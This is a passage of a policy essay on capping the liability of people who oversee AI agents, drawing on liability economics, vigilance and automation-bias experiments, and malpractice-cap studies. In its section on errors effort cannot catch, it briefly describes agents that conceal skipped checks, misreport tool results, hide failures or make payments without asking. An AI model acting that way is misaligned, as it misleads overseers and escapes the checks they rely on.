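| Recommendations that are right before the developer invests | What a liable operator does | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Does not use the system | Neither, since nobody uses the system |
| 57% to 83% | Checks before taking the risk | Operator liability |
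| 83% to 95% | Checks before taking the risk | Developer liability |
| Above 95% | Takes the risk without checking | Developer liability |

Other numbers would change the exact percentages, but developer liability always does best once systems are accurate enough. A payment agent whose proposals are nearly all correct seems to belong in the last row.

However, the model probably understates what a good payment reviewer can do. The model's check reveals only whether the agent had a sound basis for its recommendation. Since most invoices are genuine, a reviewer who learned that the agent had guessed might still be right to pay, so the check would be useless to her. A real reviewer can phone the supplier and find out whether the new bank details are fraudulent.

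### When the overseer is an employee

In all three models, a single "user" or "operator" buys the system, checks its output and pays for the harm. In the payment firm's case, the firm buys the agent, the reviewer checks its work, and either may owe the client money. When a model implies that the user should pay for everything, the firm is the natural party to do so.

Much of the models' reasoning would therefore still apply if the reviewer's liability were capped, provided the firm still owed the full loss. The firm would still have a reason to pay more for a more accurate agent. The cap would directly affect only how much effort the reviewer puts into checking, and the firm might be able to make up for that. The models also assume that whoever is liable can pay, which is much closer to true of the firm than of a clerk with $30,000.

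Economists have long used this difference in wealth to justify vicarious liability. According to a reference article on FindLaw, Kornhauser (1982), Sykes (1984) and Shavell (1987) agree that vicarious liability is more likely to benefit society the further the possible damages exceed the employee's assets. If employer and employee could both pay and could easily bargain, it would matter little which of them the law held liable, because they could agree on who took which precautions and who bore the risk.

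Vicarious liability also discourages a firm from taking on too much risky work, even if the firm cannot control how carefully its employees do that work. According to the FindLaw article, it has its full effect only if the employees are strictly liable. Under a negligence rule, the firm is not vicariously liable for a fraud that a careful reviewer would also have missed. In the earlier example, such frauds cost clients an expected $10,000 a year. Unless its contracts make it cover these losses, the firm may let the agent handle more payments than it should.

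### How the firm's liability reaches the reviewer

A firm that must pay for its employees' mistakes wants them to be careful, but may be unable to make them careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which an accident costs $500,000. Careful work takes $2,000 of effort a year and lowers the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The firm is liable for every accident, but cannot see how carefully its employees work. The most it can do is refuse to pay an employee who has had an accident.

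She would lose about $32,300 in pay. Carelessness raises the chance of that by three percentage points, which costs her about $970 on average, less than half the cost of being careful. So she is careless, even though her employer is liable for the whole loss.

If the state also fines her $100,000 after an accident, carelessness costs her about $4,000 and she becomes careful. The firm has to pay her $1,000 more a year for accepting the risk of a fine, but its expected cost for wages and accidents still falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

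This is a serious argument against a very low cap. The employee in the example is careful only if she faces at least $34,000 of personal liability on top of her lost pay. Polinsky and Shavell favour fines over damages because people will borrow from relatives to pay a fine if they could be jailed for not paying it. A cap on damages would leave such fines in place. Polinsky and Shavell also favour judging employees by a negligence standard, because it gives them a stronger incentive to be careful. They would hold firms strictly liable so that prices reflect the full harm.

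The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the firm cannot see how careful its employees are. If it could, it would discipline careless people before they had an accident. In this example, that information would be worth up to $13,000 a year per employee. Overseeing software is easier to observe than many kinds of work. The payment firm can record which invoices the reviewer opens and put invented frauds in her queue to see whether she stops them. A reviewer who fails several tests risks her job long before a client loses any money.

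Higher pay is another way to make employees careful. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997), Shavell observes that dismissal is usually the worst penalty an employee suffers for causing harm. He imagines a control-room operator at a nuclear power plant who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. The plant might pay him $70,000 so that he would lose more if he were fired. Firms have less reason to do this than would be best for society, because the extra $20,000 is an expense for the firm but only a transfer to the operator from society's point of view.

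Higher pay can also cost more than it saves. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the firm would have to pay almost $67,000, about twice the normal wage, to make an employee careful without a fine. A deployer that gives its review work to the cheapest contractor does the opposite of what Shavell describes, because the threat of dismissal does little to deter carelessness in someone who can easily find an equally bad job.

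### Decisions that only the firm can make

The quality of oversight depends in large part on things the reviewer doesn't choose, such as the agent, the length of her queue and what her screen shows. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (2025), Mayrhofer, a German lawyer, concentrates on the duties of the enterprise that combines people and AI systems. Her two practical reasons are that victims can usually identify the enterprise more easily than the individual who worked with the AI, and that the enterprise usually has more money.

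German courts require an enterprise to take precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer uses research on how people rely on AI to identify possible measures. An enterprise can make people write down their own judgment before they see the AI's, or give them advice from a second system. It can also train them to question the AI's reasoning and their own, and tell them how well the system performs and why their task matters.

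To decide which of these are reasonable, she starts from a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or

B < P × L

Suppose the payment firm could require a phone call before anyone pays into a new bank account. If the calls cost $6,000 a year and prevent $10,000 of expected fraud, the firm should require them. A reviewer who fears liability might make some of these calls on her own initiative, but only her employer can hire enough people to make all of them.

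Mayrhofer doesn't treat the test as a complete answer. She would expect more of a wealthy market leader than of a start-up. A human check is worth more when the person and the AI reach their judgments in different ways, since they are then less likely to make the same mistake. Some measures have mixed effects. Experience with a reliable system helps people understand it but may also make them stop checking.

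This form of enterprise liability still depends on the enterprise being at fault. In Germany, an employer is liable for harm done by its staff only if it was careless, although the law presumes that it was. French law is stricter. A victim may find it hard to show what a firm did wrong without knowing how both the AI system and the organisation work. If Germany capped what reviewers owe to victims and changed nothing else, a victim could recover little from a careless reviewer and nothing from an employer that had chosen and supervised the reviewer properly. Mayrhofer leaves open whether the law should make liability for AI stricter. Anyone who wants a cap for overseers has to answer that question, because somebody must bear the liability above the cap.

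### The employee as a signature

Critics of a cap can reply that a firm may want a person mainly for her signature. She clicks "approve", and the firm tells regulators and clients that a human checked the payment. With her liability capped, she has little reason to object when she is given more payments than she can check.

De Chiara and colleagues show how a liability rule can encourage empty checks. Under the rule they consider, the operator is liable for harm unless she has checked the AI's output, in which case the developer is liable. When the risky option is worthwhile anyway, the operator may check only to pass on the liability. A less effective check makes this more attractive because it is less likely to find a problem, and she remains liable if she goes ahead after finding one.

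A firm could respond in the same way if a human signature ended its liability. Take a $100,000 payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent, so that the expected loss is $100. The firm can pay for a quick glance or a proper check:

| Review | Cost of the review | Frauds caught | Firm's expected cost if a signature ends its liability | Firm's expected cost if it stays liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
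| Quick glance | $2 | 10% | $2 | $92 |
| Proper check | $20 | 90% | $20 | $30 |

The firm chooses the glance if a reviewer's signature protects the firm from liability, and the proper check otherwise. The table does not include the reviewer's own liability. The danger comes from a rule that frees the firm from liability, and firms could exploit such a rule whether or not their employees' liability was capped.

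The EU's abandoned directive on AI liability came close to a rule of this kind. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove their claims, but one recital indicated that it would not cover harm that followed a human decision if the AI had only given advice. Mayrhofer criticises this exclusion because the human "in the loop" may only appear to have influence. A company could have made claims against it harder to prove by adding a person who nearly always agreed with the machine.

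The critics have a point that a reviewer who could lose her savings may refuse a job that gives her ten seconds per invoice, or demand more money for it. By Polinsky and Shavell's figures, with a $100,000 fine at stake, an employee whose working conditions made care impossible would want about $3,000 a year more than one who could work carefully. A cap would shrink that difference, though few clerks could negotiate such a rise anyway. The same conditions would cost a fully liable firm another $15,000 a year in expected damages, which is a much stronger reason to improve them.

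In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers whether a contract could show clients that oversight is genuine. A provider would promise to pay more than the client's actual loss if its oversight failed. That promise would be too expensive for a provider that only pretended to oversee. But English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, courts may never recognise an interest in genuine oversight without a market for such promises, and that market may never develop until they do. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has published a practitioners' book that draws on this research, so he has a business interest in the subject.

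Raising the firm's penalties may not produce real oversight either. Hamdani and Klement, writing about corporate criminal liability after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage monitoring for misconduct inside it. A deployer can also hire a contractor to do the reviewing who, like the clerk, has too few assets to pay a judgment, so the deployer would have to remain liable for the contractor's mistakes as well as its employees'.

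## Can the threat of paying make people watch a reliable machine more closely?

In the economic models, the payment reviewer decides how much care is worth taking and then takes it. That is realistic for something she can simply choose to do, such as phoning a supplier, but less realistic for attention. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who watch for rare problems miss many of them even when they are trying to do well. Threats and rewards can still help, but mostly when people know what to check and have time to check it.

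### How attention fails

During the Second World War, British radar operators tended to miss submarines late in a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a plain clock face one step a second. About 24 times an hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and slightly more by the end of two hours.

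A telephone call halfway through, asking participants to do even better, improved their performance for a while. Telling them immediately whether they had caught each jump largely prevented the decline. The payment reviewer doesn't get immediate feedback, because a fraud she misses may go undiscovered for weeks.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for tools among pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. When half the pictures contained a tool, participants missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%, because they had got used to answering "no" and gave up each search sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe's group tried several ways to break this habit that failed, but short practice sessions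 with many targets and full feedback worked.

Probably far fewer than one in 100 of the reviewer's invoices are fraudulent, so testing her with invented frauds might also keep her looking for real ones. But she may miss fewer than 30% of frauds, because she can compare bank details line by line, which is easier than spotting a shape in a cluttered picture.

Automation bias arises only when a machine is helping. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced the events they needed to respond to. It failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told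 them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

These students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. The experiment suggests that people can rely on a machine too much without overestimating it, whereas people in Obidzinski and Oytana's model take too little care because they overestimate the machine. Students who used the aid still did better than those who didn't, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100 rather than about 84.

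Skitka's team then tried some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did instructing students to verify everything the aid told them, or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

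### When mistakes cost money

One experiment tested something fairly close to the threat of damages. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues gave participants $18 that they could lose during a ten-minute attention task. Participants had to press a key for nearly every picture and hold back for a rare one. In one version, each mistake cost a little money. In the other, participants lost all $18 if they made a mistake on one particular picture near the end. Their attention declined as usual in the first version but less in the second, especially if they had already practised the task.

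The threat of even a small loss can therefore keep people alert for a while. But these participants knew the crucial picture would arrive within ten minutes, whereas the reviewer might wait years for a fraud that leads to a lawsuit.

Money can also offset people's tendency to miss rare targets. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona varied the rewards for finding a target and the penalties for missing one in *Homo Economicus in Visual Search* (2009). When the rewards were high enough, participants found rare targets about as reliably as common ones. Their model explains this as people requiring less evidence before they report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. If liability works on the reviewer in the same way, she will catch more frauds but also hold more genuine payments, and clients would have to accept some of this defensive behaviour.

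Higher stakes reduce errors of reasoning much less. For *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, such as making an estimate without being swayed by an irrelevant number. Some students could earn about 100 times the usual laboratory payment, roughly a month's income. They spent 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all, because they didn't know what they were doing wrong. A reviewer who spent 40% longer on each invoice might improve more, because they could use the extra time for a specific check, such as comparing the new bank details with the old ones.

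### Having to explain a decision

Being sued costs money and also forces people to justify what they did. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of having to justify oneself, using the same kind of simulated flight. Students who expected to defend their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions in an interview made fewer automation errors. Students who expected to answer for another part of the task, such as their speed, did not improve in the same way. The only threat was the interview, with no money at stake.

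Professionals responded less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often. Perhaps that feeling made them careful, or careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported more encouraging results from 52 students who had to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and those with the worse aid made more mistakes unless the researchers had made them accountable. But the evidence is thin. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies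 of accountability and automation. He noted that both had a researcher present as an authority figure and that nobody knew how long the effects lasted. In his own experiment with 40 people, expecting an interview changed how they worked with an automated partner even without an authority figure present.

There is much more research on accountability between people, and its results are mixed. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. If they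 do know, they can choose what that person wants to hear.

What people have to answer for also matters. Under process accountability they must explain how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability they must answer for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability has generally done better in the laboratory, leading people to search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities more accurately. One explanation is that people who answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly, while people who answer for their methods know that a sensible procedure will protect them.

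*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three experiments that process accountability improved judgment on relatively simple tasks but not on complex ones, where people have to consider how several pieces of information fit together. Patil and colleagues also warn that most experiments did not tell participants what counted as a good procedure, so they had to think for themselves. Employees who already have a checklist may just follow it, even if it is poor.

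Negligence law combines accountability for process with accountability for outcome. A court asks whether the reviewer took reasonable care, but only after her decision has led to a loss. If the firm checked a sample of her decisions every month, including ones that turned out well, it would come closer to what worked in the laboratory. A cap on damages would not interfere with those checks, and she could still have to explain herself in court. If most of the improvement comes from expecting to explain oneself, lowering the sum at stake might reduce vigilance only slightly.

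### Paying people to think for themselves

Relying too much on an AI system can be a rational way to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, assume that a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the effort of working out an answer, γ the reward for being right and β the penalty for being wrong. She accepts the AI's answer if

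P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose that checking an invoice takes effort the reviewer values at $1, and that a wrong answer leaves her $20 worse off than a right one. She will accept the agent's answer even if it is up to five percentage points less likely to be right than her own. If a wrong answer leaves her $200 worse off, she will accept a gap of only half a percentage point. In this model, a cap that reduces the penalty makes people rely on the AI more.

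The experiment itself varied rewards and did not include penalties. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or pick one of 16 categories themselves. The three groups could all earn the same maximum, but in different ways:

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct on pictures where people usually beat the AI |
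|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for each correct answer | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for any correct answer of their own | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for a correct answer of their own when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus in the second row nearly stopped people from accepting the AI's answers, but they became slightly less accurate, partly because they gamed the bonus. They chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some must have reached the same answer honestly, but others admitted copying it for the money. A firm that rewarded its reviewers for signs of independent checking could get the same result.

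The targeted bonus worked better because it directed people's effort to pictures where they could improve on the AI. The overall gain was only one percentage point, and participants found the work more demanding and finished fewer pictures. Holstein and colleagues also cite research in which performance pay improved the quality of online workers' work only when extra effort could improve the result.

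Like the flat bonus, liability applies to every payment the reviewer releases, including those the agent judges better than she does. To direct her effort as the targeted bonus did, the firm would have to show her which proposals the agent was unsure about. That would not help with frauds the agent was confidently wrong about, which are the kind fraudsters try to produce.

### When the AI seems sure

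In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, but this barely reduced the quality of their own judgment. Their more serious mistake was to trust themselves too much. On the statements that the AI was confident about, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than the AI alone.

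The most accurate arrangement was to let the AI decide those statements alone and send the uncertain ones to people. The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that human help would add almost nothing to the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model.

This result weakens the case for using liability to make overseers challenge machines more often. If people who disagree with the AI are usually wrong, more disagreement means more mistakes. But the experiment counted all mistakes equally, and releasing a $1,000,000 payment to a thief is far worse than delaying a genuine one. The reviewer can also call the supplier to check.

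A different experiment shows experts deferring to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark with the AI label than with the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

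When the scores were harsh, more than half of the effect came from experts seeing the algorithm as more capable and more responsible for the result. Skitka similarly found that students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors. Even with a low cap, an overseer might still face enough liability to remember that the decision is hers.

Overseers also learn from the errors they see, but perhaps not enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they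 saw, the chance would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second. Those values are rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, but the bids differed much less between the groups than the tool's success rate did.

Participants in that study could lose real money, but always less than 50 cents at a time. Those in Esterman and colleagues' experiment could lose $18. In Angelova and colleagues' liability game, students paid for accidents out of their earnings, but they had no machine to watch. None of these experiments varied a cap on what an overseer could lose, so the effect of a cap on vigilance remains untested.

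### How people approve what agents do

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That does not prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

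These users often have a lot at stake already, since a bad command can destroy their own work. If that doesn't make them study every request, a distant threat of damages may not either. Liability could matter more for employees who approve actions that affect strangers, because they have less at stake without it.

Long use of a reliable agent may also leave people less able to find its mistakes. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it finally fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. Liability might persuade an overseer to keep practising, but it can't restore a lost skill at the moment she needs it.

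### Errors that effort cannot catch

Whether liability can do any good depends on the error. The payment reviewer might face all of these:

| What goes wrong | What would have caught it | Could liability on the reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends new bank details | A call to the supplier's known number | Yes, if she has time to call |
| An invoice is for more than the order | Opening both documents | Yes, if she has time to open them |
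| The agent makes 300 payments in a minute without asking her | A limit built into the system | No |
| The agent's explanation conceals that it skipped a check | A separate record of what the agent did | Only if she can see the record and understand it |

Lack of time alone can keep an overseer from catching an error. If the agent proposes 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. If opening the documents for each payment takes two minutes, she can properly check at most 240. A bigger penalty might make her choose those 240 more carefully, but it would not give her time for the other 760. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may accept a system's output unchecked when a task demands more than their time and mental capacity allow.

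An overseer who reads only the final summary cannot notice other kinds of error, however worried she is about being sued. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, misreport what a tool returned or hide failures in their reports. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that when a system is much better than its users, they may correctly feel that they contribute little, while outsiders such as managers hold them responsible for bad results even though they were right to trust it. It also warns that such users may intervene more than they should and make the results worse. Liability for errors that a reviewer could not have caught would give her more reason to intervene too much.

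Her firm can make some of these errors easier for her to catch. It can make the agent wait before it pays a new account, show her the original documents next to the agent's explanation, or hire a second reviewer so that each has twice as long per payment. Once the firm has made such changes, the threat of damages can affect whether she catches those errors.

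## What happened to medical care when doctors' liability was capped or removed?

Every American state has changed its malpractice law in the past half-century, many by capping damages. The US military gave some of its patients no right to sue. Researchers have compared the care patients received under these different rules, and their results are the best field evidence on how people respond when the law reduces their liability for harming others.

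*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites survey data in which 31% of American doctors had been sued for malpractice during their careers, though over 70% of the suits led to no payment. Most doctors carry insurance, so even a successful claim rarely costs them their savings.

The usual American cap limits non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain and other losses that have no price. Patients can still recover their lost earnings and medical costs in full. The cap limits what the patient receives, unlike Italy's pay-based limits for health workers, and it generally protects hospitals as well as doctors. A cap on only the payment reviewer's share of a client's loss would differ on both points.

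### Soldiers who could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines hospital care in the US Military Health System from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty soldiers treated by military doctors in base hospitals could not sue anyone for careless treatment. Their spouses could sue over their own care in the same hospitals, and soldiers could sue over care they received in civilian hospitals.

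Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways other than liability, so simply comparing soldiers' care on and off base would be misleading. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that military families who gave birth off base received slightly more intensive care and had notably better outcomes. Frakes and Gruber therefore used family members and retirees as a comparison group. These patients could sue in either place, so the gap between their care on and off base reflected differences other than liability. Any additional gap for soldiers was probably due to liability. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers who lived nearby had to go elsewhere. Their online appendix lists 15 closures.

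The two methods gave similar estimates. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulated the study, reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber show in the appendix that after a base hospital closed, care for soldiers in the area became 3–4% more intensive relative to other patients' care.

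The soldiers who could not sue did not seem to fare any worse on the outcomes Frakes and Gruber checked, which were deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents in hospital. But these events were rare, so a small increase in harm could have been hard to detect. Across all the patients in the study, about 5 in 1,000 stays were followed by death within 90 days, and about 15 in 1,000 involved a safety incident. The finding also may not apply to other patients, because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than to be paid for each test.

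Under a 1976 federal law, the Gonzalez Act, a family member who sues over a military doctor's care must sue the government instead of the doctor, so the doctor does not pay the damages. Yet care still differed between patients who could sue and patients who could not. Military doctors may have wanted to avoid the investigation that follows a claim, or a mark on their record. A cap on the damages AI overseers pay would leave both in place, so it might reduce defensive behaviour much less than the military results suggest.

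### More injuries after damage caps

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that less liability leads to lax behaviour. It compares Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that adopted no cap in that period. It measures safety using a federal agency's indicators, based on hospital billing records, of injuries that good care can usually prevent.

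The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study for Jotwell in 2015. In that version, preventable injuries rose 10% to 15% in the states with new caps, relative to the others. The increase was gradual, which could explain why studies of the first year or two after a cap had missed it. Deaths did not noticeably rise. Bates White, the consultancy where Zabinski works, summarized the published article in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* and described the finding more narrowly, as an increase in certain non-fatal events.

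This does not necessarily contradict the military study, since a 10% to 15% rise in safety incidents in the military system would mean only about two more in every 1,000 stays. Zabinski and Black also acknowledge that billing records miss many injuries and that, with only five states adopting caps, some other change in those states' hospitals could have caused the increase they found.

It is also puzzling that a cap would make insured doctors less careful. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims gets nothing. Roughly one negligent injury in 60 therefore leads to any payment. An insurer usually pays, and the doctor's premium typically doesn't go up afterwards.

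Hospitals may be responsible for some of the gradual increase in patient injuries that Zabinski and Black found. The caps reduced hospitals' liability too, and hospitals decide how many nurses to employ and how much to spend on preventing infections. If they slowly cut back on safety, injuries would rise gradually even if every doctor was as careful as before. Zabinski and Black's indicators count injured patients, so they can't show whether doctors or hospitals became less careful. If hospitals were responsible, the study is evidence against capping deployers' liability, but is much less relevant to capping overseers' liability.

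### Changing the penalty or changing the standard

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, examined damage caps, which reduce the penalty for careless treatment, and changes in what counts as careless. Many states used to judge doctors by the customs of local doctors, and about 16 of them switched to a national standard during the study period. In a state with unusually poor care, the switch raised the standard that doctors had to meet in court.

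Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 and compared states that changed their law with states that did not. The table gives the estimates with the most controls from Frakes and Jena's 2015 version, converted from logarithms into percentages. A fall in any of these measures means better care:

| Measure | After a damage cap (95% range) | After courts began to expect more |
|---|---|---|
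| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −4% (−9% to +2%) | −10%, possibly chance |
| Hospital stays that good earlier care would have avoided | −3% (−8% to +1%) | −29% |
| Serious tears during childbirth | −5% (−13% to +5%) | −26%, possibly chance |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1% (−7% to +6%) | −34% |

The caps had no clear effect on any measure, and the ranges of the estimates rule out a large decline in quality. Care seems to have improved a good deal where the national standard required more of doctors. In states where care was already better than average, the national standard arguably let doctors do less, but quality did not clearly fall.

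States with poor care might have improved anyway, but Frakes and Jena found that the improvement began only after the law changed. A more serious limitation is that their hospital records end in 2005, so the study could hardly have picked up the gradual increase in injuries that Zabinski and Black found after the caps of 2003 to 2005.

In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Jena explain the difference with a simple model. Courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Most doctors would follow those customs anyway, so reducing the penalty for departing from them changes little. The penalty matters mainly to doctors who are unsure what a court will decide is customary.

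Unlike doctors, AI overseers do work that is too new to have settled customs. The payment reviewer can't be sure whether a court would expect her to call a supplier about every change of bank details or only about suspicious ones. By Frakes and Jena's reasoning, a cap could therefore affect her more than it affects doctors. But their results suggest that telling her clearly which calls to make could improve her work more than changing the amount she might owe.

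### More tests and fewer operations

Doctors can protect themselves from lawsuits by ordering tests that patients don't need ("assurance behaviour") or by avoiding risky patients and procedures ("avoidance behaviour"). A cap might reduce both, leading to fewer tests but more risky procedures, so its effect on the total amount of care is hard to predict.

*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) followed about two million older patients a year in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, from 1999 to 2011. It compared nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with 20 that had none. Doctors in the states with new caps ordered more heart stress tests, and probably more CT and MRI scans. Most estimates put the increases at around 4% to 6%. Invasive heart procedures, such as stents and bypass surgery, did not increase and probably fell by a similar amount.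 Deaths did not change measurably.

Another study by the same group may explain why doctors with less to fear would order more tests. Doctors checking for heart disease became more willing to start with a stress test instead of catheterisation, which is more precise but invasive. They were also less likely to follow the stress test with catheterisation or surgery. They evaluated about as many patients for heart disease as before. With less fear of a lawsuit, doctors may have become more comfortable with some uncertainty about the diagnosis.

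That explanation fits the heart tests better than the extra CT and MRI scans, and the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. The study also covers only older patients in the part of Medicare that pays doctors for each service. Testing may have fallen among military doctors partly because fewer of them earned extra money by ordering tests.

All five states in Zabinski and Black's study are among these nine. After the same caps, doctors there seem to have performed fewer invasive heart procedures, some of which were probably defensive, and hospital patients seem to have suffered more preventable injuries. If both findings are right, the caps both reduced defensive behaviour and increased lax behaviour, although the two studies covered different patients.

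The evidence on childbirth is also mixed. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, a 2008 study by Currie and MacLeod found that damage caps led to more caesarean sections and more complications. Doctors may have felt freer to operate when it was convenient or profitable. Greater fear of lawsuits can't explain the extra operations, because the caps reduced that risk. Other studies found no effect on caesareans, and a few found that caps reduced them in lower-risk pregnancies.

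The payment reviewer's firm could misread its figures in the same way. Suppose, before her liability was capped, she held too many genuine payments and refused clients whose payments were unusual. With a cap, she might release more of the ordinary payments but take on those clients, whose payments she has good reason to hold. The total number of holds could stay the same even though her work had improved.

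### Emergency doctors

Georgia, South Carolina and Texas went further for emergency care. They raised the standard of proof or fault so that, broadly, emergency doctors are liable only for gross negligence. Because these laws largely remove liability for ordinary mistakes, they are an unusually direct test of whether fear of that liability leads to unnecessary care.

Reducing doctors' liability seems to have reduced care only a little. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Waxman and colleagues (2014) found lower charges per visit in Georgia after the state reduced emergency doctors' liability, but no clear effect on charges in the other two states studied and no clear reduction in diagnostic testing. Emergency doctors may have ordered tests for other reasons, such as habit, or may not have trusted the new law to protect them. These results concern how much care patients received, so they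 cannot show whether doctors also became more careless.

One study suggests that emergency doctors admit more patients to hospital in response to malpractice claims. Quinn, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, examined about 235,000 emergency visits by patients who had fainted but had no obvious serious illness. Guidelines generally advise against admitting such patients, but doctors admitted 19% of them. When a state's rate of paid malpractice claims rose by one per 100,000 people, the share admitted rose by 6.7 percentage points.

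Quinn and colleagues found no such link for appendicitis, where doctors have little choice about admission. They take this as a sign that the result for fainting reflects defensive behaviour. But they had only 2,029 appendicitis patients, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one for fainting. Admissions for fainting were also falling as new guidelines spread, so if claims were falling at the same time for unrelated reasons, the link could be a coincidence.

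Quinn and colleagues also argue that damage caps are a poor measure of how threatened doctors feel. Some caps are above $1 million, and any risk of a lawsuit may frighten a doctor whatever the maximum award.

### What the reviews found

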